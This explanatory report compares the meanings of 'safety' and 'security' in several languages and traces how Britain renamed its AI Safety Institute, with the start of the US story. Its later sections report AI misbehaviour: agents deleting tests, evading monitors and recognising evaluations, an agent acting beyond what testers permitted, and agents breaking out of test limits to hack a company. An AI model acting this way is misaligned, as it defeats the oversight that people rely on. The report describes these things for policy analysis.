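# Safety and security in the names of AI institutes and laws, in English, Chinese and other languages

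## What safety and security mean, and how languages divide them

The English words "safety" and "security" both mean protection from harm. Engineers generally use "safety" for protection from unintended harm, such as a fire or a failed brake, and "security" for protection from people who attack, steal or sabotage. Many languages have one everyday word for both, such as *anquan* (安全) in Chinese, *Sicherheit* in German and *seguridad* in Spanish.

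The choice of word became political once governments began to deal with AI. Since late 2023, several have founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States replaced its own with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The international network of these institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name. How much these changes matter depends partly on what the words mean, which English speakers disagree about.

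### Cause, direction and the state

People most often distinguish the words by cause, using "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for intentional harm. For example, when a hospital's AI system misreads an X-ray, the problem is one of safety if the cause was a flaw in the image, but one of security if an attacker planted false examples in the system's training data.

An example from communications in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) shows why it matters in practice whether harm is accidental or deliberate. Alice sends Bob a message *m* over a noisy line, along with a checksum *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes the number from the message *m′* that reaches him, and if CRC(*m′*) differs from *S*, he knows that noise has damaged something. This method fails against Eve, an eavesdropper who changes the message on purpose, because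 she can compute a new checksum for the altered message. To protect against her, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Unlike noise, an attacker can study a defence and work around it, so tools that are sufficient against accidental errors can be useless against deliberate changes.

Other writers separate the words by direction, using safety for protecting people from the system and security for protecting the system from people. Classifying by cause or by direction gives the same answer in easy cases. A chatbot that invents a dose of medicine is a safety problem, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is a security problem. The answers differ when a poisoner gets a recipe from a chatbot that is working normally. The harm is deliberate, which points to security, but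 it runs from the system to the public, which points to safety. They also differ when an employee uploads a company's model to a public server by mistake. The cause is an accident, which points to safety, but the system is what needed protection, which points to security.

Governments also use "security" to mean national security, the protection of the state, chiefly against other states, terrorists and spies. This is the work of defence ministries and intelligence agencies. This sense depends more on how much is at stake than on the cause or direction of the harm. An engineer in AI security may work on passwords and access rights, while a minister who speaks of AI security may be thinking of a foreign army.

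### Two definitions that do not draw the same line

Lin and colleagues, computer scientists at Ohio State University, wrote their paper because researchers and officials were using the two terms interchangeably. They define AI safety as a system's ability to "avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. They define AI security as a system's ability to "remain resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". A secure system in this sense protects confidential information, stays unaltered and continues to run during an attack.

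They say safety covers biased or false answers, failures in unfamiliar conditions, objectives that do not match what people want, and the long-term danger from very capable systems, up to human extinction. They place poisoned training data, stolen models and prompt injection under security. In a prompt injection attack, someone gives a model instructions that override the ones it should follow. They add that one kind of failure can cause the other. If an attacker takes over a self-driving car's controls and the car then crashes, the takeover is a security breach and the crash is a safety failure.

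*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), which catalogues risks for companies that use AI, draws a different line, roughly between protecting a system and shaping how it behaves. Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, also sells security products, and its researchers start from the customer's system. They define AI security as "protecting AI systems from unauthorized use, availability attacks, and integrity compromise", together with keeping AI accountable. AI safety means helping systems "behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values".

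The two schemes differ in how they classify a computer virus that a chatbot writes for a criminal. Cisco's security side lists 19 goals that an attacker may have and 40 techniques for reaching them. Its safety side lists 25 categories of harmful content, including false statements, unauthorized medical advice, malware, terrorism, child exploitation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cisco's researchers sort by the system's output, so the virus falls under safety even though the criminal asked for it deliberately. Lin and colleagues sort by intent, so they list preventing the deliberate misuse of chatbots to produce malicious code under security. If the criminal had to trick the model past its refusals, Cisco's researchers count the trick as a security attack and the virus as a safety violation.

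The two schemes also classify control differently. Chang and colleagues put accountability under security because companies now give permissions to AI agents, which take many steps towards a goal with little supervision, and the agents' actions have to stay "transparent, auditable, and controllable". Lin and colleagues list shutdown mechanisms and human oversight under safety.

Neither scheme separates safety from security cleanly. Someone who asks for a virus from a model that will provide it has not attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations. The request therefore falls outside Lin and colleagues' definition of security, and counts as a security matter only through their general appeal to intent. Cisco's accountability concerns how a system behaves, so by Cisco's own division it should fall under safety.

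A third usage is broader still. According to Lin and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, an assessment by an international group of experts, counts malicious use of AI as a safety matter and keeps "security" for resilience against technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks. They trace this breadth to the mid-2000s, when people worried about future superhuman machines began using "AI safety" for the whole task of keeping such machines beneficial. Some of them kept using the term this way as they took on new dangers. By 2016 the term was also being used more narrowly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential paper of that year, dealt with accidents and treated defence against malicious people as a neighbouring field.

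A move from "safety" to "security" therefore means different things under different definitions. A body that strictly followed Lin and colleagues' definitions would stop working on misaligned objectives and start working on malicious use. Under Cisco's, it would stop working on most questions about what a model will write for a terrorist, but would still have to keep AI agents under control.

### Accident, misuse, misalignment and loss of control

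Four narrower terms have steadier meanings. An *accident* is unintended harm from a system that fails or that someone uses badly, as when a nurse trusts a dose the system invented. *Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a fraudster clones a voice. (Lin and colleagues also apply the word to people who rely in good faith on a model's bad advice, which makes it overlap with *accident*.) *Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not want. For example, an agent asked to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

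Unlike the other terms, "loss of control" names a condition rather than a way in which harm comes about. It could result from a shutdown switch that does not work, a person who releases a self-copying agent on purpose, or a capable system that resists correction. Whether it is a safety or a security matter therefore depends on how it happened.

Accidents are safety problems on almost any reading. Misuse is a security problem if we classify by cause, but often a safety problem if we classify by direction, as the virus example shows. Misalignment fits neither test well.

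Judged by cause, misaligned objectives are a safety problem, because neither the developers nor the users intend the harm. Lin and colleagues accordingly file them under safety, and write that the "adversary" in such cases is usually complexity or uncertainty. That description suits a system that blunders because it has learned a slightly wrong goal, but it is much less apt for a system capable enough to take account of the people who check it. Such a system might behave well whenever it detects a test, switch off a monitor that gets in its way, or leave awkward facts out of its reports. Checks designed for accidental errors will then pass things they ought to reject. Its overseers need security practices: independent checks, narrow permissions, records the system cannot edit, and the assumption that it knows the defences. They need these whether or not the system has intentions in any deep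 sense, because its behaviour adjusts to the checks.

The direction of the threat doesn't separate safety from security either. A misaligned system is a safety problem because people need protection from it. But if it copies its own weights to an outside server or alters its own logs, it is both the threat and the thing a security team is supposed to protect. Lin and colleagues analyse security in terms of an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. The adversaries they name are all human: hackers, criminal organizations, agents of states and malicious insiders. They don't list misaligned systems, which would behave most like malicious insiders.

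### A reactor accident and a theft

Nuclear engineers have used both words for decades, and the distinction between them is settled, though it still fails in some cases. The main authority is the International Atomic Energy Agency, a body within the United Nations system that sets standards for civil nuclear power.

Suppose that a flood knocks out the pumps that cool a reactor. The core overheats, the fuel melts and radioactive material escapes. This is a matter of nuclear safety, which the IAEA (2022) defines in its glossary of safety and security terms as proper operating conditions, the prevention of accidents and the limiting of their consequences, to protect workers, the public and the environment from undue radiation. Engineers imagine particular accidents and design the plant to keep releases within acceptable limits if one of them occurs. The method works because a flood is not deliberately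 aimed at the cases the designers left out.

If a technician carries small amounts of plutonium out of a fuel plant over several months, the theft is a matter of nuclear security, even if the plant runs perfectly and nobody receives a dose. The IAEA defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorized acts "involving or directed at" nuclear material and its facilities. A typical security measure is the two-person rule, which requires at least two authorized people who know the work to be present, so that each would notice if the other did something forbidden.

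Safety and security can rank the same object in opposite ways. The IAEA starts with the type and quantity of nuclear material when it categorises how closely the material must be guarded, and two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium belong in the top category. Fuel that has been in a reactor may drop one category while its radiation exceeds a set level at a distance of one metre, because intense radiation makes the fuel very hard to steal. That radiation is also a grave hazard to the people who handle the fuel.

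Sabotage blurs the contrast between safety and security. If someone deliberately cuts the power to the cooling pumps, the core melts just as it did in the flood. The IAEA acknowledges that there is "not an exact distinction" between the general terms. It says that security concerns intentional acts by people, while safety concerns harm from radiation more broadly, "whatever the cause". The terms therefore overlap, and nuclear safety covers more than protection from accidents. The Agency's safety principles include malicious acts among the incidents to prepare for. The IAEA published an earlier edition of the glossary in 2018 and also issued it in Chinese. Its working rule is that recovering stolen material belongs to security, while dealing with any radiation that follows belongs to safety.

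The Agency began with separate terms for safety and security. Its guidance on protecting nuclear material from theft dates from 1975 and its first published safety glossary from 2007. It combined the two sets of terms in one volume only in 2022, and the foreword warns that differences in usage remain, especially in security. Officials stress the common ground. World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security* (2019) reports that delegates at a forum were told the topics are distinct but interlinked, and share the goal of protecting people, society and the environment.

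Two details of the IAEA's usage matter for AI. Its safety principles explicitly cover loss of control over a reactor core, so in the nuclear field loss of control is a safety term. A reactor core, however, has no aims and does not react to its operators' plans. The IAEA's definition of security names people as the source of the threat, so a literal reading would exclude a machine that behaves like a saboteur.

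### How other languages mark the difference

The IAEA publishes in several languages, and its translators have found three ways to translate "safety" and "security".

French has a noun for each concept. The IAEA's *Glossaire de la sûreté et de la sécurité nucléaires de l'AIEA* (2024) uses *sûreté* for safety and *sécurité* for security. Spanish has only *seguridad*, so the IAEA's *Glosario de seguridad nuclear tecnológica y física del OIEA* (2022) adds adjectives, using *seguridad tecnológica* ("technological") for safety and *seguridad física* ("physical") for security. In Russian, *yadernaya bezopasnost* (ядерная безопасность) means nuclear safety, and adding *fizicheskaya* ("physical") changes the meaning to nuclear security. The IAEA's *Глоссарий МАГАТЭ по вопросам безопасности* (2018) used *bezopasnost* alone in its title. The 2022 edition added security terms, and its title changed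 to "nuclear and physical" *bezopasnost*.

Chinese distinguishes nuclear safety, *he anquan* (核安全), from nuclear security, *he anbao* (核安保), by the last character. The *bao* in *anbao* means to guard or protect. The Chinese state has endorsed both terms. They appear in the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), which China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed by consensus in four languages. China had coordinated the preparation of the first edition. The safety chapter has entries such as "criticality accident", an unintended nuclear chain reaction, while the security chapter has entries for the theft of radioactive material and for devices built to expose the public to radiation. The glossary takes its definition of nuclear safety from the IAEA and does not define nuclear security. For general readers, the IAEA Bulletin's *核安全和核安保* (2016) explains *anquan*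 through standards that protect people from radiation and *anbao* through keeping material away from terrorists. A later issue, *核安保塑造未来* (2024), uses *anbao* in its title.

So Chinese speakers can mark the difference when they want to, but *anbao* has a limited reach. It suggests guards, gates and physical protection, and Chinese speakers call cybersecurity *wangluo anquan*, with the general word. *Anbao* is not used for the security of states either. The P5 glossary includes "positive security assurances", promises by nuclear-armed states to help a country without nuclear weapons if it suffers or faces a nuclear attack, and the Chinese term is built on *anquan*. Even specialists do not always use *anbao* for security. In a note on security in the general sense, including energy, food and water, the IAEA's English text of 2022 has "nuclear security", and the matching sentence in the Chinese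 edition of 2018 has *he anquan*. In the Agency's mission statement, the English phrase "safe and secure" becomes *anquan* and *kekao*, "reliable".

In China's AI laws, standards and party documents, *anquan* can cover both accidents and attacks. Drafters could separate the two by adding a qualifier or, for some purposes, writing *anbao*. But *anquan* is the ordinary choice, and a drafter can use it without deciding between the two meanings, so the word alone does not show what a rule is meant to prevent.

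Having two words does not guarantee a stable division either. In French, *sûreté* and *sécurité* swap meanings between the nuclear industry and aviation. The Office québécois de la langue française, Quebec's official authority on French, gives *sûreté aérienne* as the equivalent of "aviation security", which covers measures against malicious acts, and *sécurité aérienne* as "aviation safety", which covers the construction and maintenance of aircraft, air traffic and staff training. Checking a wing for metal fatigue is therefore a matter of *sécurité*, while the same check on a reactor vessel is a matter of *sûreté*. The office lists both terms in a vocabulary of *sécurité aérienne*, so *sécurité* also names the whole field.

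In France, GAENA's *La sûreté des installations nucléaires de base* (2024), a briefing from a group of retired nuclear staff, similarly presents *sûreté nucléaire* as only one component of *sécurité nucléaire*, which also covers radiation protection and the fight against malicious acts. The IAEA uses *sécurité* more narrowly in French, to mean security as distinct from safety. GAENA's *Sûreté et sécurité nucléaire* (2024) notes that the two words mean the same by etymology, but that in practice their meanings vary with company culture.

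Japanese has borrowed the English word *security*. Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC) writes nuclear security as *kaku sekyuriti* and uses *anzen*, the Japanese reading of the characters for *anquan*, for safety management. The nuclear terms in seven languages compare as follows.

| Language | General word | Nuclear safety | Nuclear security | Source of the nuclear terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
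| Chinese | 安全 *anquan* | 核安全 *he anquan* | 核安保 *he anbao* | P5 Working Group; IAEA |
| German | *Sicherheit* | *nukleare Sicherheit* | *nukleare Sicherung* | common usage |
| Spanish | *seguridad* | *seguridad tecnológica nuclear* | *seguridad física nuclear* | IAEA |
| French | *sécurité*, *sûreté* | *sûreté nucléaire* | *sécurité nucléaire* | P5 Working Group; IAEA |
| Russian | безопасность *bezopasnost* | ядерная безопасность *yadernaya bezopasnost* | физическая ядерная безопасность *fizicheskaya yadernaya bezopasnost* | P5 Working Group |
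| Japanese | 安全 *anzen* | 原子力安全 *genshiryoku anzen* | 核セキュリティ *kaku sekyuriti* | NMCC for security; common usage for safety |
| Korean | 안전 *anjeon* | 원자력 안전 *wonjaryeok anjeon* | 핵안보 *haek anbo* | common usage |

Korean and Japanese also have separate words for two things that English calls "security". In Korean, *boan* (보안) is the security of buildings and data, and *anbo* (안보) is the security of the state. *Anbo* comes from the same two characters as the Chinese *anbao*, which in the nuclear glossaries refers to guarding material. In Japanese, *sekyuriti* is used for locks and networks, and national security is *anzen hosho* (安全保障), literally a guarantee of *anzen*. A Korean or Japanese translator therefore has to decide whether "AI security" means protecting computer systems or defending the country.

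## Britain: the AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

When British ministers put "security" into their institute's name in February 2025, they meant national security and the protection of citizens from crime. An earlier government had defined both "AI safety" and "AI security" when it founded the institute in 2023. Under those definitions, "AI safety" covered nearly everything the institute was meant to do, while "AI security" covers only a small part of it.

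### From taskforce to institute

According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute originated in a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of three leading AI developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak said they told him that AI was improving faster and faster, that this would matter greatly for government, employment and national security, and that the pace surprised even them.

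His government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and put an initial £100 million into it. The taskforce's jobs were to research the safety of advanced AI, find new uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. That November, Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and announced a permanent AI Safety Institute. The institute took over the taskforce's safety work, its researchers and its chair, Ian Hogarth. The science ministry kept the other two jobs, so the new body dealt only with risk.

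UK ministers told Parliament in a policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI advanced quickly or in unforeseen ways. It would test advanced models, do research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It would have no power to regulate, and it would not certify systems as safe or decide whether companies could release them. It would depend on the companies for access to their models. Ministers promised to keep the institute's yearly funding at the taskforce's 2024 to 2025 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

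### What "safety" covered in 2023

The policy paper ends with a list of working definitions, in which the UK government defined AI safety as understanding the harms that AI can do, preventing them and making them less severe. The definition covers harm that someone intends as well as harm that nobody does, whether it affects one person or the whole world, and it includes physical, psychological, social and economic harm. The institute's subject therefore explicitly included both accidental harm and misuse.

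The government defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from malicious actors who might disrupt, damage or steal them, or leak information about them. Both safety and security were in scope.

"Safety" in this sense is as broad as in the *International AI Safety Report*, so it covers even a terrorist learning from a chatbot how to grow a pathogen. "Security" means roughly what it means to a network security engineer. Readers using these definitions would expect an "AI Security Institute" to protect AI systems from hackers.

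The paper set out four areas for early tests:

- *Dual-use capabilities*: how much a model could help someone commit cybercrime, acquire weapons, misuse biology or chemistry, or run a disinformation campaign.
- *Societal impacts*: psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, and damage to democracy and to trust in institutions.
- *System safety and security*: how well a model's safeguards hold up, which testers would find out partly by attacking them.
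- *Loss of control*: whether a model could deceive its human operators, copy itself without help, or adapt when people try to intervene.

Ministers called failures of control "accidents", which makes them a matter of safety, as accidents are in the nuclear field. They added that the institute might track whether AI systems could help create more powerful ones, since that could bring rapid advances. Three years later, the institute's most urgent public warning was about AI that helps create more powerful AI.

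The founding paper also covered national security. Ministers argued that only governments could run some tests, because the tests needed very sensitive knowledge, and promised that the institute would draw on defence and intelligence specialists. But they presented national security as one part of safety, and the paper gave at least as much space to bias, manipulation and public trust.

### The announcement in Munich

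Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, days after world leaders had met in Paris for an AI summit. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the change to economic growth as well as national security. Ministers hoped that public confidence in AI would lead businesses to adopt it faster. The "Plan for Change" was the government's general programme.

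According to the release, the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. It would look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children, to support the government's plan to outlaw possession of AI tools optimised for that purpose. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber defence.

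The release also said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", so that its focus would be "clearer than ever". In 2023, ministers had listed bias among the subjects for tests and suggested that researchers might develop techniques for finding it in training data. They had not mentioned freedom of speech, although tests for disinformation and manipulation could easily raise questions about it.

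Kyle nevertheless said in the release that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document, where the government describes a new team, a "reset" and a "revitalised" institute, and removes bias from the list. The two are consistent only if the institute had never done much work on bias, despite the plans in its founding paper.

Every specific danger in the release involves people deliberately misusing AI. Kyle spoke of protecting citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". The release does not mention AI systems escaping human control, or failing and accidentally hurting people. Someone with no other source would have concluded that the institute had dropped these two original concerns.

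### What Kyle told Parliament

Ten days later Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science, innovation and technology. Kyle (2025) repeated the release's reasons for the change almost word for word, then added a new paragraph. He cited the *International AI Safety Report* for the warning that risks might come from malicious people and also "from the models themselves", if AI systems act without the checks and balances of people directing them. He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but "we cannot afford to ignore them".

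In that paragraph Kyle brought loss of control back under security by presenting it as one of the security risks of tomorrow, so a threat could now count as a security threat without a human attacker. Earlier in the letter, he had explained that the institute would test all models, open or closed and whatever their origin, because "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from". The principle also fits his later paragraph on loss of control.

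The letter also differs from the release on bias. Kyle still excluded it, but he explained that his department was dealing with it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funded the development of remedies for bias and discrimination. This did not fully replace the founding paper's proposal that a state body test the most advanced models for biased reasoning before and after their release.

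Kyle named a second programme, AI assurance, for "adopting AI safely and responsibly across the economy". This is the closest the letter comes to discussing ordinary accidents, such as a hospital system misreading a scan, and Kyle assigned them to officials outside the institute. The letter does not include the promise that the work would not change.

On the same day the government published Kyle's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to both Houses of Parliament. It includes the passage on risks from models and adds that the institute "will be critical to this mission", a commitment that is not in the letter to Onwurah. Kyle also made a softer claim of continuity, telling Parliament that the new name better reflected the team's remit and "the priorities they have always focussed on". In the press release, the exclusion of bias applied to the institute's future work, but Kyle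 described it to Parliament as existing practice, writing that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias.

| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Press release, 14 February 2025 | Letter to Onwurah, 24 February 2025 | Statement to Parliament, 24 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Among the four test areas | Central | Central | Central |
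| Fraud and child sexual abuse | No mention; "cyber-criminality" only | Central, with a new team | Central, with a new team | Central, with a new team |
| Bias | Among the four test areas | Outside the focus | Outside the focus; a task for other parts of the department | Not central; a task for other parts of the department |
| Loss of control | Among the four test areas | No mention | A risk of tomorrow | A risk of tomorrow; the institute "critical" |
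| Accidental harm | In the definition of safety | No mention | Only through AI assurance, elsewhere in the department | Only through AI assurance, elsewhere in the department |
| Continuity | Takes over the taskforce's work | Work "won't change" | No promise | Same priorities as always |

The audiences may explain some of the differences. The release went to journalists covering a security conference, and it also announced a separate agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Onwurah's committee scrutinises the department, and its members were likely to ask what had happened to the original remit. Someone who read only the press release would have a mistaken idea of what the government wanted the institute to do.

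### Critics, and a defence from the chair

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI, objected to the direction of the change. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the group's chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. She pointed out that hackers can exploit weaknesses in such models, and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them.

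Khlaaf partly welcomed the change, because the institute might now investigate these weaknesses. But she feared that "under the banner of security" it would apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and clear the systems before they were ready. She asked for independent evaluation, insulated from industry partnerships. She did not mention bias or misaligned AI. Her complaint was that the government, in the name of national security, might neglect the security of the AI systems themselves, which is what the 2023 paper had meant by "security".

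Others read the new name as a concession to business. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* discussed it alongside Kyle's reassurances to large technology companies about a planned AI bill and the priorities of the United States. The press release's language about growth supports this reading. But looser scrutiny of companies would have meant less testing, and in his letter Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models of every kind from every country.

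Hogarth gave the main defence of the name, saying that the "Institute's focus from the start has been on security" and that its scientists had concentrated on serious risks to the public. He said this in the press release, so he was not replying to these critics, but his remark did address the suspicion that the institute had changed course.

The founding paper only partly supports Hogarth. Two of the four test areas covered weapons, cybercrime and broken safeguards, and Sunak recalled that national security had come up at the 2023 meeting. But another area covered manipulation, discrimination and trust in institutions, which are security matters only in a very loose sense. Loss of control counts as security only if the word covers dangers from machines as well as from people. Hogarth may have been right about how the scientists spent their time, but ministers in 2023 had asked for more than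 that.

### The work under the new name

After the renaming, the institute dropped bias but kept much of its original scope, including misalignment, as its research agenda and grants show. In May 2025, three months after the speech in Munich, it published an agenda with separate headings for alignment (research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), control (research on limiting the damage from a system that doesn't) and autonomous systems. Work on societal questions continued in a reduced form, under headings for human influence and society's resilience.

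The institute also continued to fund safety research after dropping "safety" from its name. In May 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, the government announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety", meaning how society can withstand the spread of AI, including deepfakes and cyberattacks. In July 2025, under its new name, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on the classic safety problem of misaligned AI, or how to keep advanced AI systems under human direction. The second fund is larger, but the two sums are not strictly comparable because Canada's institute, companies and charities also backed the Alignment Project.

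Ministers continued to include the subject when describing the institute's work. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces an answer that Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government minister in the House of Lords, gave that October to a question about turning the institute into a regulator. She listed cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and "risks from autonomous systems", but not bias or ordinary accidents. She did not address binding powers in that passage, and said that existing regulators should govern most AI systems at the point of use.

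In its research on misuse, the institute also found Anthropic's Mythos model substantially more capable at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). On 15 April 2026 the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that the most serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, but that new models were becoming able to do work that had needed rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software. The name "AI Security Institute" suggests this kind of danger to most people.

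Testing for misuse has also revealed misbehaviour by AI systems themselves. The institute's website has an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), critics of the race to build more powerful AI, link to the report in an essay in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* when describing an incident in which an Anthropic system manipulated people. A cyber test is meant to measure what a criminal could do with a model, but if the agent does something the testers did not permit, the test also provides evidence of misalignment. A team that specialises in attacks is likely to see such behaviour early, because it gives agents tools, targets and difficult goals.

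The institute's record is less reassuring on the independence Khlaaf demanded. It still relies on companies to hand over their models, as it did in 2023. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, which the article still calls the "AI Safety Institute". At around the same time, Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, faced questions in the House of Commons about AI's dangers. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just put the chance that AI could threaten humanity's survival within ten years at more than 10%. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security".

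Onwurah wrote to the AI minister on 4 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test limits and hacked another company. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the incident meant for the country's "AI safety framework" and whether voluntary commitments from companies were still sufficient. She was still using "safety" a year and a half after Kyle had written to her about security. Three days later, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, a director of the institute, that a request for a meeting in July had not been confirmed until that week.

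Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute kept Britain in touch with the United States and China as they developed more powerful agents, but was on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew that autumn. A tester without legal powers depends on good relations with the companies it tests, and that arrangement becomes harder to defend as its findings become more alarming.

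### The letter of 29 November 2026

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the institute's most prominent public document about AI risk, deals largely with machines that people may be unable to control. The institute's two directors wrote the four-page letter, dated 29 November, and the government published it the next day at Burnham's request (AI Security Institute, 2026).

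The directors were most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better versions of themselves without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as writing that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", because companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

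The fullest account of the figures is in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post whose title means "what could possibly go wrong". The post adds its own conclusions about European regulation and has a more alarmed tone than the letter, so its figures deserve more weight than its framing. OpenAI reports that for each day its researchers work, they each direct an average of almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI models lead 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

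About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor. An automated monitor flags about 100,000 records, and people look at about 50 of them. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's current model, and found that it recognised the test in 85% of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise it. A model that recognises tests may still behave well outside them, but its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that it will.

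GPT-6.2 Astra also missed 19% of the known violations when it monitored another model. When the testers also gave it the other model's written reasoning, it missed 51%. If the result holds for other models, companies that use AI to monitor AI cannot assume that more information will improve supervision.

The letter also covers attacks by people. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the doubling time had fallen to under five months with newer models, and the strongest models since then are improving faster still. Doubling every eight months means growing about 2.8 times in a year, and doubling every five months means growing about 5.3 times.

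Under its new name, the institute had warned the prime minister about misalignment and loss of control, and had treated cyberattacks as part of the same acceleration. Its concern with AI that builds AI goes back to the section on loss of control in its founding paper, and its directors wrote of "safety techniques". In February 2025 Kyle had counted risks from the models themselves among the risks of tomorrow, and by November 2026 the institute was reporting measurements of them.

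### Burnham on human control

Burnham used the letter the day after its date, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament that questions the prime minister. His office published his main points in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). His central principle was that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

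He asked for agreement on four guardrails. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Second, governments and the public should hear about the risks, and developers should report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. Fourth, the public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors". The first guardrail describes alignment and human oversight in plain words, and misuse appears only in the last, whereas in February 2025 the emphasis had been on misuse.

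The Prime Minister's Office used "safety" for the goal and "Security" in the name of the body that would help to reach it. Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries "to help ensure the safety of frontier AI models", and it will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The offer expands the international role of the institute, which already coordinates the international network of such bodies. In Britain the arrangement remained voluntary. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation of their models, but announced no legal duty to submit them.

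The hearing also showed how closely the government had come to link the two kinds of danger. The week before, a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. Woollacott reports that more AI-assisted attacks reached the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. With that attack on the front pages, a minister has good reason to put defence against criminals first, regardless of what an institute's directors write about self-improving machines.

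The funding covers the same mixture of purposes. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the Budget added £500 million to the £200 million from the last review of government spending. The new money will pay for tests of frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The £500 million is five times the taskforce's original £100 million, but the government did not divide it between these purposes. Most of it could go to protecting hospitals from hackers, so the total does not show how much more the institute will spend on testing whether people can still control the most capable models.

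## The United States: from Safety Institute to Standards and Innovation, and a bill for Security

The American counterpart of the British institute has had three names in three years, and a bill in the House of Representatives would give it a fourth. In June 2025 American officials removed "safety" from the name but, unlike British ministers, did not replace it with "security". Most of the duties they gave the renamed center nevertheless concern security in one sense or another.

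Throughout these changes the center has stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards for industry. Like the British institute, the center cannot regulate companies and tests their models only with their agreement.

### The institute under Biden

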